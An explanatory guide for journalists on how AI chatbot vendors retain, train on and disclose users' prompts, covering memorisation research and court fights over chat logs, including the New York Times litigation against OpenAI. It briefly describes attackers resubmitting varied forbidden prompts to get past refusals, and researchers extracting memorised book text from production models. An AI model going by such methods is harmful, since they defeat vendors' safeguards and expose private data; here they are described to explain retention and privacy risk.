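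Google's customers have more settings to turn off. According to Google's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention*, Gemini models cache data for up to 24 hours by default, and one of Google's interfaces stores conversations unless the developer turns this off. If the model uses Google Search, Google keeps the search queries for up to three days, and the customer can't prevent this. The queries are not tied to a customer, but they can contain names from the prompt. For newsrooms that need zero retention, Google recommends a different search product.

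Microsoft offers approved customers "modified abuse monitoring", under which it does not store prompts for human review or have employees read them. Software may still check each prompt as it arrives. Customers can confirm that storage for abuse monitoring is off by checking that a setting called "ContentLogging" has the value "false". This makes the arrangement easier to verify than most similar promises, although customers are still relying on Microsoft's own description of its system.

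OpenAI can keep some data even from customers with zero data retention. It keeps images that its software flags as possible child abuse material. It may also withdraw zero retention for particular customers and models if this is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. It must notify the customer in writing, after which it may store flagged content and have people read it. A newsroom should decide in advance who will receive this notice and whether staff should then stop using the model for source material.

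### Stricter terms for the most capable models

In 2026 some vendors stopped routinely offering zero data retention for their most capable models. Since 9 June, under its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, Anthropic has kept prompts and outputs for 30 days when customers use its Mythos-class models, which include Claude Fable 5. This applies to organisations that previously had zero retention. The terms for other Claude models have not changed.

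Anthropic says it stores conversations because some misuse only becomes visible across many requests. An attacker might send hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden prompt in the hope that one works, and software can't detect that pattern if the requests aren't stored. Anthropic says its staff can't read the stored conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers can read them in certain cases, such as when software flags possible harm, and a tamper-proof log records every access. The company deletes the data after 30 days unless its software has flagged it or the law requires longer storage.

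In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models*, published on 19 August 2026, OpenAI said it would keep offering zero data retention and introduced a system called Private Safety Processing. The customer stores its own prompts and responses, and OpenAI's software examines them there for patterns of misuse. If the software finds a problem, OpenAI learns the type of activity and its severity, but its staff don't see the text.

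This is better for a source than letting OpenAI's staff read flagged chats, but it requires the customer to store material that might not otherwise exist. A newsroom that chose zero retention to avoid keeping a log of its prompts would now have one on its own systems, where an attacker could steal it or a litigant could ask for it.

A newsroom can also lose zero retention by buying a model through another company. Google's *Advanced AI Safety Addendum*, which customers must accept before using certain models on Google Cloud, lets Google store prompts and responses outside the customer's account for up to 30 days and have people review them if necessary. The addendum applies "regardless of any previous elections" by the customer. Google's list of affected models includes every version of Claude Mythos and Claude Fable, and OpenAI's GPT Astra, Sol, Terra and Luna. Some model providers can exempt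 a project if the newsroom gets their approval. A newsroom with zero retention at OpenAI may therefore not have the same protection when it uses an OpenAI model through Google.

Anthropic's and Google's accounts of where retained data goes don't fully match. Anthropic says that when a customer uses its covered models through Google Cloud, the retained data stays in Google's environment. Google says that customers using Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5 must enable sharing of this data with Anthropic for abuse monitoring. Both could be true if Anthropic's software examines the data inside Google's systems, but a newsroom should get a written answer about who can see it.

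For many reporting tasks, the simplest solution is to use a less capable model outside the covered group, which can still run under zero retention. Summarising a 40-page file, for example, probably doesn't require Anthropic's best model.

### The 2025 order to keep deleted chats

A court can override a vendor's normal deletion schedule. In 2025 a federal court in New York, hearing a copyright case that news organisations had brought against OpenAI, ordered the company to keep chats that users had deleted.

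OpenAI (2025) described the early history in a court filing. On 13 January, The New York Times and another group of newspapers asked the court to make OpenAI preserve all users' prompts and outputs, including those users had chosen not to keep. The court refused and told the two sides to discuss the privacy and technical problems. On 12 May, the newspapers raised the matter again, now joined by the Center for Investigative Reporting, a nonprofit news organisation. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang issued the preservation order the next day.

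In a filing that sought to have the order lifted, OpenAI said the news organisations suspected that people who used ChatGPT to get around paywalls were more likely to delete their chats. OpenAI called this speculation and said that, by the news organisations' own estimate, only 0.006% of the data might be relevant. OpenAI said it had offered them two anonymised random samples, one of the chats it normally kept and one that also included chats it would normally have erased, so that experts could test whether the deleted chats were different. It said the news organisations rejected the offer.

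According to OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025), the order covered ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team, and API customers without zero data retention. ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu were exempt, as were API requests under zero data retention, because OpenAI had never stored them. The exemption for Enterprise became clear only at a hearing on 27 May, two weeks after the order. A small newsroom paying for Team, a business plan, therefore had no more protection from the order than a reporter with a free account.

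OpenAI's duty to keep new data ended on 26 September 2025, but in an update on 22 October the company said it was still storing a limited set of user data from April to September because The New York Times continued to demand it. The requirement no longer covered conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. OpenAI said it held the rest in a separate system that only a small legal and security team could open, and that it was not giving this data to the newspapers or the court at that time. The court separately ordered OpenAI to produce 20 million de-identified chats.

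The saved data probably includes chats that users deleted in April, before the order, because OpenAI normally takes up to 30 days to erase deleted chats. If a reporter deleted an interview on 20 April, it would have disappeared from her history more than three weeks before the judge ruled. But OpenAI might not have erased it until 20 May, when the order was already in force.

Ryan Kriger, a University of Vermont lecturer and former Federal Trade Commission attorney, told Bloomberg Government that a company that really cared about privacy wouldn't collect so much data in the first place (*OpenAI's Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert*, 2025). This is a fair criticism of OpenAI for keeping chats indefinitely by default, but it is weaker for deleted chats, most of which OpenAI would have erased within weeks if the court had not intervened.

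### Leaks and changes of ownership

A security flaw can also expose a chat to a stranger without any legal demand. Freedom of the Press Foundation's newsletter *Chatbots aren’t the best at keeping secrets* describes one that security researcher Sandeep Hodkasia found in Meta's AI chatbot. When a logged-in user edited a prompt, Meta's system gave the prompt and the new answer an identification number. If Hodkasia changed the number, the system returned someone else's prompt and answer, because it didn't check whether he had permission to see them. Meta has fixed the flaw. The newsletter doesn't report how many chats were at risk or whether anyone else had exploited it.

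A strong password or two-factor login couldn't have prevented this, since the person looking at the reporter's chat would have been logged in to their own account. Deleting old chats would at least have left less to find, assuming Meta's system stopped returning them.

Users can also expose data themselves by sharing a link. Google warns that anyone with the public link to an app made in Canvas, a Gemini feature for building documents and small programs, can view and edit the app's saved data. The app's creator can also save that data elsewhere. If a reporter uses a colleague's Canvas app to sort leaked records, deleting her own chat may not remove what she entered into the app.

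OpenAI says that when a developer links its API to an outside service, that service's retention policy applies to whatever the model sends there. Even if the newsroom has zero retention with OpenAI, a passage from the hospital file might remain on another company's server.

The company holding the data can also be sold. The genetic-testing company 23andMe filed for bankruptcy in March 2025, and that summer TTAM Research Institute, a nonprofit led by 23andMe's co-founder Anne Wojcicki, bought it, including its customers' genetic data. A transcription or AI company that fails could sell its customers' files in the same way. A reporter who trusted the original company would then have to decide whether she trusts the new owner, possibly years after the interview.

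### What remains in the hospital case

Suppose the hospital reporter used a personal ChatGPT account and deletes the chat on 1 March. It disappears from her history immediately, and OpenAI should erase it by 31 March. The following may remain:

- **The uploaded files.** If ChatGPT saved the transcript and the 40-page file to Library, they stay there until she deletes them separately.
- **A de-identified copy.** OpenAI's 30-day promise doesn't cover a chat that it has already separated from her account. The copy might no longer lead to her, but it could still contain the details that identify the employee.
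- **A copy under a legal or security exception.** OpenAI can keep the chat for longer if a court order or a security problem requires it.
- **The newsroom's copy.** If compliance software captured her prompts, they remain searchable until the newsroom's retention period ends, or for longer under a legal hold.
- **Data at connected services.** Anything that ChatGPT sent to another company's service stays there under that company's terms.

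A reporter can delete the files in her ChatGPT Library and ask her newsroom whether it records her prompts. Her chat history won't show whether OpenAI made a de-identified copy of a chat before she deleted it.

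## Can an AI model trained on a journalist's material give away a source?

If the hospital reporter left her personal ChatGPT account on its default settings, OpenAI may use her chat, including the employee's interview, to train later models. Journalists often worry that the chatbot will then repeat the interview to another user. In his guide for journalists, *How to judge (and minimise) the risk of using sensitive information* (2026), Paul Bradshaw says there are no publicly documented cases of this. Experiments show that models can memorise parts of their training text, so such a leak is possible. But an interview pasted once is much less likely to leak this way than from the stored chat.

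### Who trains on chats by default

OpenAI trains on chats from the Free, Plus and Pro plans unless the user switches off "Improve the model for everyone", according to its *What if I want to keep my history on*. OpenAI's *Business data privacy, security, and compliance* says the company does not train on Business, Enterprise, Edu or API data unless the customer opts in. It also doesn't train on temporary chats unless the user saves them and the account allows training, according to its *Data usage for consumer services FAQ*.

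Until 2025, Anthropic trained on consumers' chats only if they had explicitly reported the material to the company, according to *Position*, a paper on privacy risks in AI systems (Mireshghallah and Li, 2025). That year, Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* gave existing users of the Free, Pro and Max plans until 8 October to accept new terms and decide whether to allow training. After that date, they had to choose in order to keep using Claude. Anthropic presents this as a free choice, but *Anthropic's Claude to Begin AI Training on User Chats by Default*, a note from ICAI, an Indian accountancy institute, told readers to switch the setting off before clicking "Accept". Anyone who clicked straight through would have agreed to training. The change doesn't apply to Claude for Work, Claude for Education, Claude for Government or the API.

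Free Gemini and Copilot accounts also allow training by default, according to Bradshaw, while business accounts and APIs tend to exclude it. Mireshghallah and Li report that xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, automatically enrolled all users of the social network X in training. A freelancer with a personal account is therefore more exposed than a staff reporter using the newsroom's account.

### What an opt-out leaves behind

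OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, updated in March 2026, promises only to keep "new conversations" out of training after a user opts out. If the reporter uploaded the interview on Monday and opted out on Tuesday, the promise doesn't clearly cover Monday's chat. Anthropic's 2025 terms apply to new and resumed chats, so resuming an old conversation can make it eligible for training. Deleting a Claude conversation keeps it out of future training.

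Neither step removes the interview from a model that has already been trained on it. Training makes small changes to billions of numbers, and the changes from one interview are mixed with those from all the other text. The model contains no separate copy of the interview that the company can find and delete.

Opt-outs also have exceptions. Mireshghallah and Li quote an OpenAI policy under which a thumbs-up or thumbs-down may let the company train on the whole conversation, even if the user has opted out. Bradshaw quotes an account of Anthropic's privacy policy that describes a similar exception for conversations the company's systems flag for safety review. A reporter can avoid the first exception by never rating an answer, but can't control which conversations Anthropic's systems flag.

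OpenAI and Anthropic both say they reduce or obscure personal data before training. Software can recognise an email address or a phone number fairly easily, but it might well leave in a source's remark about working nights.

### How a model memorises a passage

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions, to make the token that actually came next in the training text more probable. The model mostly learns general patterns, such as how people describe a night shift. Sometimes it learns a passage so closely that it can reproduce it word for word, which researchers call memorisation.

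The probability that a model will produce a passage is the product of the probabilities it gives each token. If a model gives each of 50 tokens a 50% chance, it will produce the passage about once in a quadrillion attempts. At 99% per token, it will do so about 60% of the time. A model can therefore have learned something about a passage without any realistic chance of repeating it. In tests on books, *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) found evidence of memorisation in passages too improbable for anyone to draw out by repeated prompting.

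Several factors make memorisation more likely:

- **Repetition.** Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, inserted book passages, biographies and chats up to 256 times into training sets of 100 billion or 500 billion tokens. More copies led to stronger memorisation, but the same number of copies had less effect in the larger set.
- **Model size.** In the same experiments, models with 8 billion parameters memorised text after fewer copies than models with 1 billion.
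- **Timing.** Models forgot text that appeared only in the first quarter of training. They memorised more when it appeared in the last quarter.
- **Distinctive details.** *Beyond Disclosure* (2026) lists rare or unique strings among the things that models memorise more readily. An unusual surname is an example.
- **Fine-tuning on a small set.** Fine-tuning is further training that adapts an existing model to a task. Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TRAP*, found more memorisation with smaller data sets, higher learning rates and longer training.

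Developers can reduce memorisation by stopping training when the model no longer improves on text it hasn't seen. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues found that this removed much of the memorisation, and that model size then had no consistent effect. But stopping early helped least with rare, hard-to-predict details inside otherwise ordinary text. A source's name in an interview about staffing is such a detail.

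A model usually needs to see a text more than once to memorise it, but some evidence suggests that a single exposure is not always safe. In *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (2026), the largest of a group of simple one-layer models could memorise a new sequence after seeing it once. Commercial chatbots are built and trained very differently, so the result shows only that one exposure can be enough in some models.

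### What researchers have extracted

Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showed in 2021 that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, could reproduce personal contact details from its training data. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes later work that extracted training text from commercial systems despite their safeguards.

In 2025, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues gave four commercial models the opening of a book and asked them to continue it (*Extracting books from production language models*, 2026). The researchers recovered 95.8% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* almost word for word from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. Most of their attempts on other books recovered 10% or less. A bestselling novel is a poor comparison for the hospital interview because the training data probably contains many copies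 and quotations of the novel. The researchers also had the book's opening to prompt with, which an outsider wouldn't have for the interview.

In *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models*, Borkar, Mireshghallah and Smith (2026) used real ChatGPT conversations. They fine-tuned a model with 1.4 billion parameters on a million short sequences, showing it each one once. They then gave it the first 50 tokens of a sequence and checked whether it produced the next 50 exactly. Excluding sequences the model could already complete before fine-tuning, it did so for about 4% of the chat sequences, compared with 0.015% of ordinary web text.

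Much of the memorised chat text was repeated or followed a template, so the 4% figure probably overstates the risk to a source. In one comparison, short strings from memorised passages appeared a median of about 5,100 times elsewhere in the training set, compared with 105 times for similar passages that the model hadn't memorised. Most of the hospital interview would be more like the passages that weren't memorised. However, memorisation of chats rose about 2.5 times for each tenfold increase in model size, in tests that stopped at 14 billion parameters. Nobody can safely extend that trend to a much larger commercial model trained on far more text.

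In *Unmasking the Secret Code*, Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) tested whether a model would remember a secret from a conversation. They gave invented bank customers four-digit codes and included the codes in a fine-tuning set of about 10,000 examples. After training, they ranked all 10,000 possible codes by the probability the model assigned to each for a given customer. The score was log₂(10,000) − log₂(rank of the correct code), which is 13.29 when the correct code ranks first.

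When the code appeared in both the customer's message and the reply, the median score stayed below 1.2 even after 64 repetitions. More than 4,000 wrong codes typically ranked ahead of the right one, which is little better than chance. When the researchers hid the code in the message but left it in the reply, the median score reached the maximum by 16 repetitions. When the code was visible in both places, the model could learn to copy it from the message instead of memorizing it.

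This is fairly reassuring for the reporter. If she pastes a transcript and asks for a summary, any name in the reply is also in the transcript, so the model can copy it from there. But the experiment trained the model to predict only the replies. If a vendor also trains its model to predict the text that users upload, the model can't copy the name from an earlier message. A privacy filter could also increase the risk if it removed a name from the transcript but missed it in the summary.

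The hospital already has a list of 45 suspects, so it could ask the model only which of them fits the interview. Wei and colleagues ran a similar test with invented chat users, giving a model a description of a user and ten possible usernames. At best, the model chose correctly 34% of the time, compared with 10% by chance, and that was for chats that appeared 64 times in the training data. For an interview that appears once, the advantage over guessing would probably be much smaller.

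The risk is greater if a newsroom fine-tunes its own model on a small collection of interviews. Furukawa and Oprea (2026), in *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models*, fine-tuned models on medical and legal conversations containing invented personal details, and tried to recover a named person's email address, city or date of birth. Knowing even a little about the person's circumstances could substantially improve the attack. The attack required access to the model's token probabilities, which a chatbot's normal interface doesn't show but someone inside the newsroom might be able to see.

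### Will the chatbot tell the next user?

If a reporter enters an interview into ChatGPT, training can't reveal it to someone who opens ChatGPT a minute later. The company first has to select the chat, train a model on it and release that model. Bradshaw notes that the training data for GPT-5.6 stopped in mid-February 2026, months before he wrote. The new model would also have to have memorised the passage, and someone would have to enter a prompt that drew it out.

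That person would also have to know that the answer was real. When Cooper and colleagues asked a model to complete Wikipedia passages with ten more tokens, it correctly guessed the endings of passages it had never seen about 24% as often as it completed those from its training data. Chatbots also invent facts, especially about people who rarely appear in their training data. If the hospital asked a chatbot who had leaked the file, a confident answer could just as easily put an innocent nurse under suspicion.

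A reporter can't test whether a model will leak a secret from its training data by pasting the secret into a chat and asking for it back. Cooper and colleagues found that when the prompt contained the text, a model repeated text it hadn't been trained on as reliably as text it had.

### Features that do repeat the text

Some AI assistant features can repeat an interview exactly, even if the model wasn't trained on it. Memory features in Copilot, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok add details saved from one conversation to the prompt in a later one. Mireshghallah and Li warn that a chatbot in voice mode might read a private detail aloud in public.

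Search over stored files works in a similar way. The software finds relevant passages and gives them to the model, which can then quote them. If the reporter saves the transcript in a shared workspace, a colleague who asks about night shifts at the hospital could see the employee's words within seconds and may not know they are confidential.

Turning off training doesn't turn off memory or folder search. The reporter has to check the memory settings separately, and the newsroom has to control who can search each folder.

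### Why the stored chat is the greater risk

A stored chat contains the whole interview, usually linked to the reporter's account. Anyone who obtains it can read the interview, even if the model memorised none of it. Stored chats have been exposed repeatedly. In January 2025 security researchers found an open database belonging to the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, with more than a million lines of logs, including chat histories. Mireshghallah and Li also describe a breach at OmniGPT the following month that exposed more than 34 million messages.

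Users have exposed their own chats through public links. Bradshaw reports that the researcher Henk van Ess found more than 100,000 ChatGPT conversations through searches in 2025 and another 90,000 from several chatbots in 2026. Governments can also ask for stored chats. OpenAI received 75 government requests for content in the second half of 2025 and disclosed data in 62 cases.

No training leak is known, but comparing that with these numbers somewhat overstates the difference, because an open database is easier to recognise than a memorised sentence. Still, the way each kind of leak happens also suggests that open databases are the greater risk. Mireshghallah and Li argue that researchers have overrated the danger of models repeating text they saw only a few times during their initial training, though they consider the risk from fine-tuning real.

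Opting out of training is still worthwhile, because it is free and the company can't easily undo training later. But it doesn't protect the copy in the reporter's chat history.

Outsiders can't reliably estimate the remaining training risk because AI companies don't publish enough detail about which chats they select, how often they train a model on each one, or how many names their filters miss. In Columbia Journalism Review's *Should AI Write My Headline?* (2026), Anika Collier Navaroli writes that people outside these companies have no idea what happens to a draft after a journalist pastes it into a chatbot. A failed attempt to extract the interview wouldn't rule out the risk either. *Sleeping Secrets* (2026) cites evidence that information can remain recoverable from a model that has largely stopped revealing it.

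## Can a court make a reporter or newsroom hand over prompts?

A US court can order a newsroom to hand over its reporters' prompts if they are relevant to a lawsuit and no privilege protects them. Reporter's privilege, a legal right to refuse to reveal sources or unpublished material, may cover some prompts. Its strength varies by state, and it is usually weaker when the reporter is being sued.

In the copyright litigation between news organisations and OpenAI, The New York Times persuaded a judge to let it withhold its employees' prompts from OpenAI. Another ruling required OpenAI to hand over 20 million conversations from ordinary ChatGPT users, some of whom may have been journalists.

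### The Times's internal chatbot

ChatExplorer is a chatbot the Times built for its staff, using OpenAI's models through the API. The Times opened it to employees generally in December 2023, two weeks before it sued OpenAI and Microsoft. According to MediaPost's *OpenAI Imbroglio*, 512 employees used it. In July 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft asked the court to make the Times produce every prompt and reply.

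They wanted the logs for their fair use defence. Fair use is a US rule that allows some copying without permission, depending partly on the purpose of the copying and its effect on the market for the original. OpenAI argued that the logs would show journalists using its models to research, edit and summarise, and so support its claim that the models help journalism.

In September 2025 the magistrate judge refused the request, mainly because the logs weren't relevant (Wang, 2025, *Opinion & Order re: NYT ChatExplorer Logs*). The lawsuit concerns OpenAI's and Microsoft's copying of Times articles, so it doesn't matter what Times employees later did with the models. The employees' use also couldn't show whether other people treat ChatGPT as a substitute for the newspaper. OpenAI also wanted to show that its models have many lawful uses, but the Times can't infringe its own copyright, so its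 use would always be lawful. Everyone already agreed that Times staff used the models for ordinary work, and the individual prompts would have added little.

The Times did give its opponents some documents about AI, which it said covered its use of OpenAI's models in reporting, its staff training and its policies, including its guidance on ChatExplorer. A newsroom should therefore write its AI rules assuming that an opposing lawyer may read them.

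Wang's reasoning on relevance would help the hospital reporter much less. If the hospital sued her for libel, her prompts about the leaked file could show what she knew before publication and whether she doubted it, so a judge would probably find them relevant.

### The cost of reading 80,000 prompts

Wang added that producing the logs would have been out of proportion to the needs of the case even if they had been relevant. The Times said its lawyers would have to check each of more than 80,000 entries for reporter's privilege and attorney-client privilege, which protects confidential communications between lawyers and their clients. Wang assumed one minute per entry, two lawyers working 60 hours a week each, and a rate of $750 an hour:

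- 80,000 minutes ÷ 60 = about 1,333 hours
- 1,333 hours ÷ 120 hours a week = about 11 weeks
- 1,333 hours × $750 = about $1 million

OpenAI replied that the logs would fit in a spreadsheet of less than two gigabytes and that most of them were unlikely to be privileged. But someone would still have to read them to find the privileged ones. Wang called one minute a conservative estimate, and it seems short to review a prompt with a long document pasted into it.

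The same arithmetic does little to protect an individual reporter. If the 80,000 entries were spread evenly over 512 employees, each would have about 156, which one lawyer could read in under three hours for about $2,000. If the hospital asked only for the 60 prompts that mentioned its file, the lawyer would need an hour. The newsroom couldn't credibly object to the cost, so it would have to rely on privilege.

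Wang didn't decide whether reporter's privilege covered the ChatExplorer prompts. But she found that the Times hadn't given up any privilege in them by suing, because the case wasn't about how the Times used the models.

OpenAI objected to the ruling in October 2025. MLex's *OpenAI challenges discovery order withholding internal New York Times AI chats* (2025) quotes OpenAI's argument that the Times's uses of the models are "powerful party admissions" that the technology is transformative. The objection was still pending on 10 December 2025. OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*, a running account of events up to October 2026, lists the company's successes in court but no reversal of this ruling. OpenAI would have had good reason to announce a reversal, so the ruling probably stands.

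### How the Times lost five months of logs

OpenAI also complained that the Times had failed to preserve ChatExplorer logs from November 2023 to March 2024. The Times's in-house lawyers had ordered a legal hold, but the employee responsible for it mistakenly thought the system already kept the logs for a year. The Times stored them in a section of Sumo Logic, a log storage service, that kept data for only 90 days.

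OpenAI wanted to question a Times representative under oath for four hours about the lost logs. Wang called the loss inadvertent and refused the request because the missing logs were as irrelevant as the surviving ones. OpenAI still says on its website that the Times "secretly deleted evidence". The Times admits losing the logs but says it was a mistake.

When the Times discovered the error, it moved the logs to a section with a 360-day limit and copied them to Amazon storage with a ten-year limit. By August 2025 it had captured about 20,000 more entries in two months. If a Times reporter pasted source material into ChatExplorer, the newspaper may keep it for ten years instead of 90 days because of a copyright dispute unrelated to the source.

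### The order to produce 20 million conversations

The news organisations also wanted to know how often ChatGPT reproduced their articles for its users. They first proposed a sample of 1.4 billion conversations, then asked the court for 120 million, and eventually accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million. OpenAI began using its own software to remove names and other personal details from the sample.

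In October 2025 the news organisations wanted the whole sample, while OpenAI wanted to search it for strings of words from their articles and produce only the conversations that matched. OpenAI proposed using software to sort the rest by type and count them, so that nobody on the other side would have to read them. The news organisations estimated that at most 0.006% of conversations were relevant to their claims, which would be no more than 1,200 of the 20 million.

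In November, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million. District Judge Sidney Stein affirmed her decision on 5 January 2026, and OpenAI says it has complied.

OpenAI (2025) had argued in its appeal to Stein that removing names wouldn't make the conversations safe. Its software removes names, contact details and identifying numbers, but isn't designed to remove private information that doesn't directly identify someone, and OpenAI gave investigative journalism as one example. The company also accused the court of inconsistency, since Wang had let the Times keep similar material in its own logs private. As a party to the case, the Times had lawyers to defend its prompts, while ChatGPT users had no chance to object.

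In a letter to the court, News Plaintiffs (2025) called OpenAI's concern for its customers' privacy "simply a pretext" to avoid producing evidence.

Stein agreed with Wang that three safeguards were enough: the sample was small compared with the tens of billions of conversations OpenAI kept, OpenAI had removed identifying details, and a protective order restricted how the parties could use the material. ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* quotes his finding that Wang had "adequately balanced" users' privacy against the relevance of the documents.

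OpenAI had relied on an earlier case in which an appeals court overturned an order to disclose thousands of wiretapped conversations. Stein found the comparison weak, according to National Law Review's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026), because the people in that case didn't know they were being recorded, while ChatGPT users had given their words to OpenAI voluntarily. He also held that Wang didn't have to choose the least intrusive method. Conversations unrelated to the news organisations' articles could still be relevant, since OpenAI planned to argue that people mostly use ChatGPT for other things.

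This explains much of the apparent inconsistency. The way millions of people use ChatGPT bears on OpenAI's defence, whereas its use by Times employees is of little help in showing what OpenAI copied. But this difference doesn't explain why the lawyers needed to read whole conversations when counts might have been enough.

The point about voluntary disclosure is also weaker for sources than for users, since it was the hospital reporter, not the employee, who chose to paste the interview into ChatGPT. The interview could identify the employee even without a name. The protective order is the employee's most useful safeguard because it keeps the conversations away from the hospital. OpenAI says its access controls are designed to prevent the Times from copying or printing material that isn't directly relevant, but lawyers and experts working for other news organisations could still read the interview.

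### Why a freelancer is more exposed

The sample came only from consumer accounts. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025) reports that it ran from December 2022 to November 2024 and excluded Enterprise, Edu, Business and API customers. It therefore excluded prompts that Times reporters entered in ChatExplorer, which uses the API, but could have included the same prompts typed into a freelancer's personal ChatGPT account. Small newsrooms with Business accounts were also excluded, although the 2025 preservation order had covered them.

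Any one conversation is unlikely to be in the sample. If OpenAI held 20 billion conversations and chose at random, each had a one in 1,000 chance of selection. But a freelancer with 300 conversations would then have about a one in four chance of having at least one in the sample.

The Times could also claim reporter's privilege for its logs and pay lawyers to argue for it. Nobody made that argument for individual freelancers whose chats were in the sample. OpenAI argued for its users' privacy in general, but it couldn't know which conversations involved a promise of confidentiality to a source.

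In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce even more logs, 88 million outputs from before it introduced a filter to stop ChatGPT from reproducing protected books and articles, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). In a separate case brought by music publishers, Anthropic had agreed in 2025, before the order for 20 million conversations, to produce a sample of five million prompts and replies. Few of these logs produced in discovery are likely to become trial exhibits, but a source may be identifiable as soon as someone on the other side reads the log.

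The disputes over logs continue. Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* reports that the news organisations asked the court to sanction OpenAI, partly for allegedly deleting ChatGPT conversations. Rijo's *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (2026) reports that at the start of November 2026 the parties were waiting for a ruling that could decide the case without a trial.

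### Does using a chatbot give up a privilege?

In February 2026, two federal judges reached opposite results on whether people who use a chatbot to prepare for a legal case can keep those conversations from the other side. Neither case involved a journalist, but lawyers seeking a reporter's prompts could use arguments from both.

In *United States v. Heppner*, a New York case, Bradley Heppner used Claude to write reports about his possible defence against fraud charges and later shared the reports with his lawyers. Agents seized them when they searched his home. Judge Jed Rakoff ruled that attorney-client privilege didn't protect the reports, partly because Claude isn't a lawyer and Heppner's lawyers hadn't told him to use it. Rakoff also found that the conversations weren't confidential, because Anthropic's privacy policy let the company collect prompts and replies, use them for training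 and disclose them to others, including government authorities.

Rakoff also rejected Heppner's claim to work-product protection, which shields material prepared for litigation from the opposing side. Heppner had written the reports on his own initiative, and they didn't reflect his lawyers' strategy at the time. Rakoff suggested the result might have been different if Heppner's lawyers had directed him to use Claude.

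In *Warner v. Gilbarco*, a Michigan case, the plaintiff represented herself and used ChatGPT to help with her lawsuit. The defendants asked for records of her AI use, but Magistrate Judge Anthony Patti denied the request, treating the material as work product. A person gives up work-product protection by showing the material to an opponent or sharing it in a way that makes it likely to reach one. Patti held that typing it into ChatGPT did neither, and described AI programs as tools, not persons.

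The two decisions conflict less than they appear to. Attorney-client privilege depends on confidentiality, so a vendor's right to read and disclose a chat can defeat it. Work-product protection can survive disclosure to an outsider, unless the outsider is an opponent or likely to pass the material to one. Warner was also acting as her own lawyer, while Heppner had lawyers but was working without their direction.

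Some reporters could be in Heppner's position. If the hospital reporter pastes her draft into a chatbot and asks whether the hospital could sue, attorney-client privilege may not cover her question or the answer. She would be safer asking the newsroom's lawyer, who could decide whether to use an AI tool.

### Reporter's privilege has different requirements

Most of a reporter's prompts have nothing to do with legal advice, so they would have to qualify for reporter's privilege to be protected. Much of Rakoff's reasoning doesn't apply to that privilege. A reporter's notes don't need to involve a lawyer to qualify, so it doesn't matter that Claude isn't a lawyer.

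His point about vendor terms is more of a threat. A lawyer for the hospital could argue that the reporter stopped treating the interview as confidential when she gave it to a company whose terms let the company read and disclose her chats. How much that argument matters depends on which law applies.

The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, Connecticut and Vermont, generally requires a litigant seeking information about a confidential source to show that it is highly relevant, that the claim depends on it, and that it isn't available elsewhere. In *Gonzales v. National Broadcasting Co.* (1999), the court held that unpublished material has some protection even when it isn't confidential. A litigant only has to show that such material is likely to be relevant to a significant issue and isn't reasonably available elsewhere. So even if a judge decided that a chatbot's terms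 had ended the confidentiality of an interview, the reporter might still have this weaker protection.

That protection can help in practice. Techdirt reported that in July 2026 the Justice Department withdrew subpoenas to Times journalists in a leak investigation after Judge Arun Subramanian pointed out that the department had ignored the Second Circuit's rules. The subpoenas didn't concern AI prompts, but the same rules would be a natural starting point for a dispute over prompts in that court.

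State shield laws, which protect journalists from having to reveal sources or unpublished material, treat disclosure differently. Under New York's law, a journalist who voluntarily discloses specific information to someone the law doesn't protect loses the protection for that information. An opponent could argue that this includes disclosure to a chatbot vendor. The journalist could answer, as Patti did in *Warner*, that a chatbot is a tool and that typing into it doesn't disclose anything to a person. That answer would be weaker if the vendor's employees had read the chat. Under Washington, D.C.'s shield law, a journalist who shares part of the information keeps the protection against compelled disclosure, so the hospital's argument would be harder to make there.

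The type of account could also matter. Rakoff relied on a policy that allowed Anthropic to train on users' chats and disclose them. A newsroom whose contract forbids training and restricts employees' access would have better evidence that it meant to keep the material confidential. This gives the hospital reporter another reason to avoid a personal account, although a good contract doesn't guarantee that a court will uphold the privilege.

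### A reporter who is sued is in a weaker position

David Bodney, a lawyer who has defended news organisations for more than 40 years, thinks the First Amendment should protect a reporter's prompts, depending on the circumstances. In *Could journalists' AI prompts be subpoenaed?*, an interview published by the Howard Center, an investigative journalism centre at Arizona State University, he compares a prompt to a question that a reporter asks a source. He says a reporter's prompts would give an opponent "a roadmap into the reportorial process".

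Bodney thinks a reporter has a better chance of protecting prompts when they are only a witness in someone else's lawsuit. Suppose a patient sues the hospital over unsafe staffing and demands the reporter's chat log. The reporter can argue that the patient should first question hospital managers and obtain the hospital's own records, and a judge may well agree.

If the hospital sues the reporter for libel, its lawyers will want to know what she believed when she published the story, and her own records may be the best evidence. A public official or public figure who sues for libel in the United States must prove "actual malice", meaning that the journalist knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. In *Herbert v. Lando* (1979), the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment doesn't prevent these plaintiffs from asking about a journalist's state of mind and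 editorial decisions.

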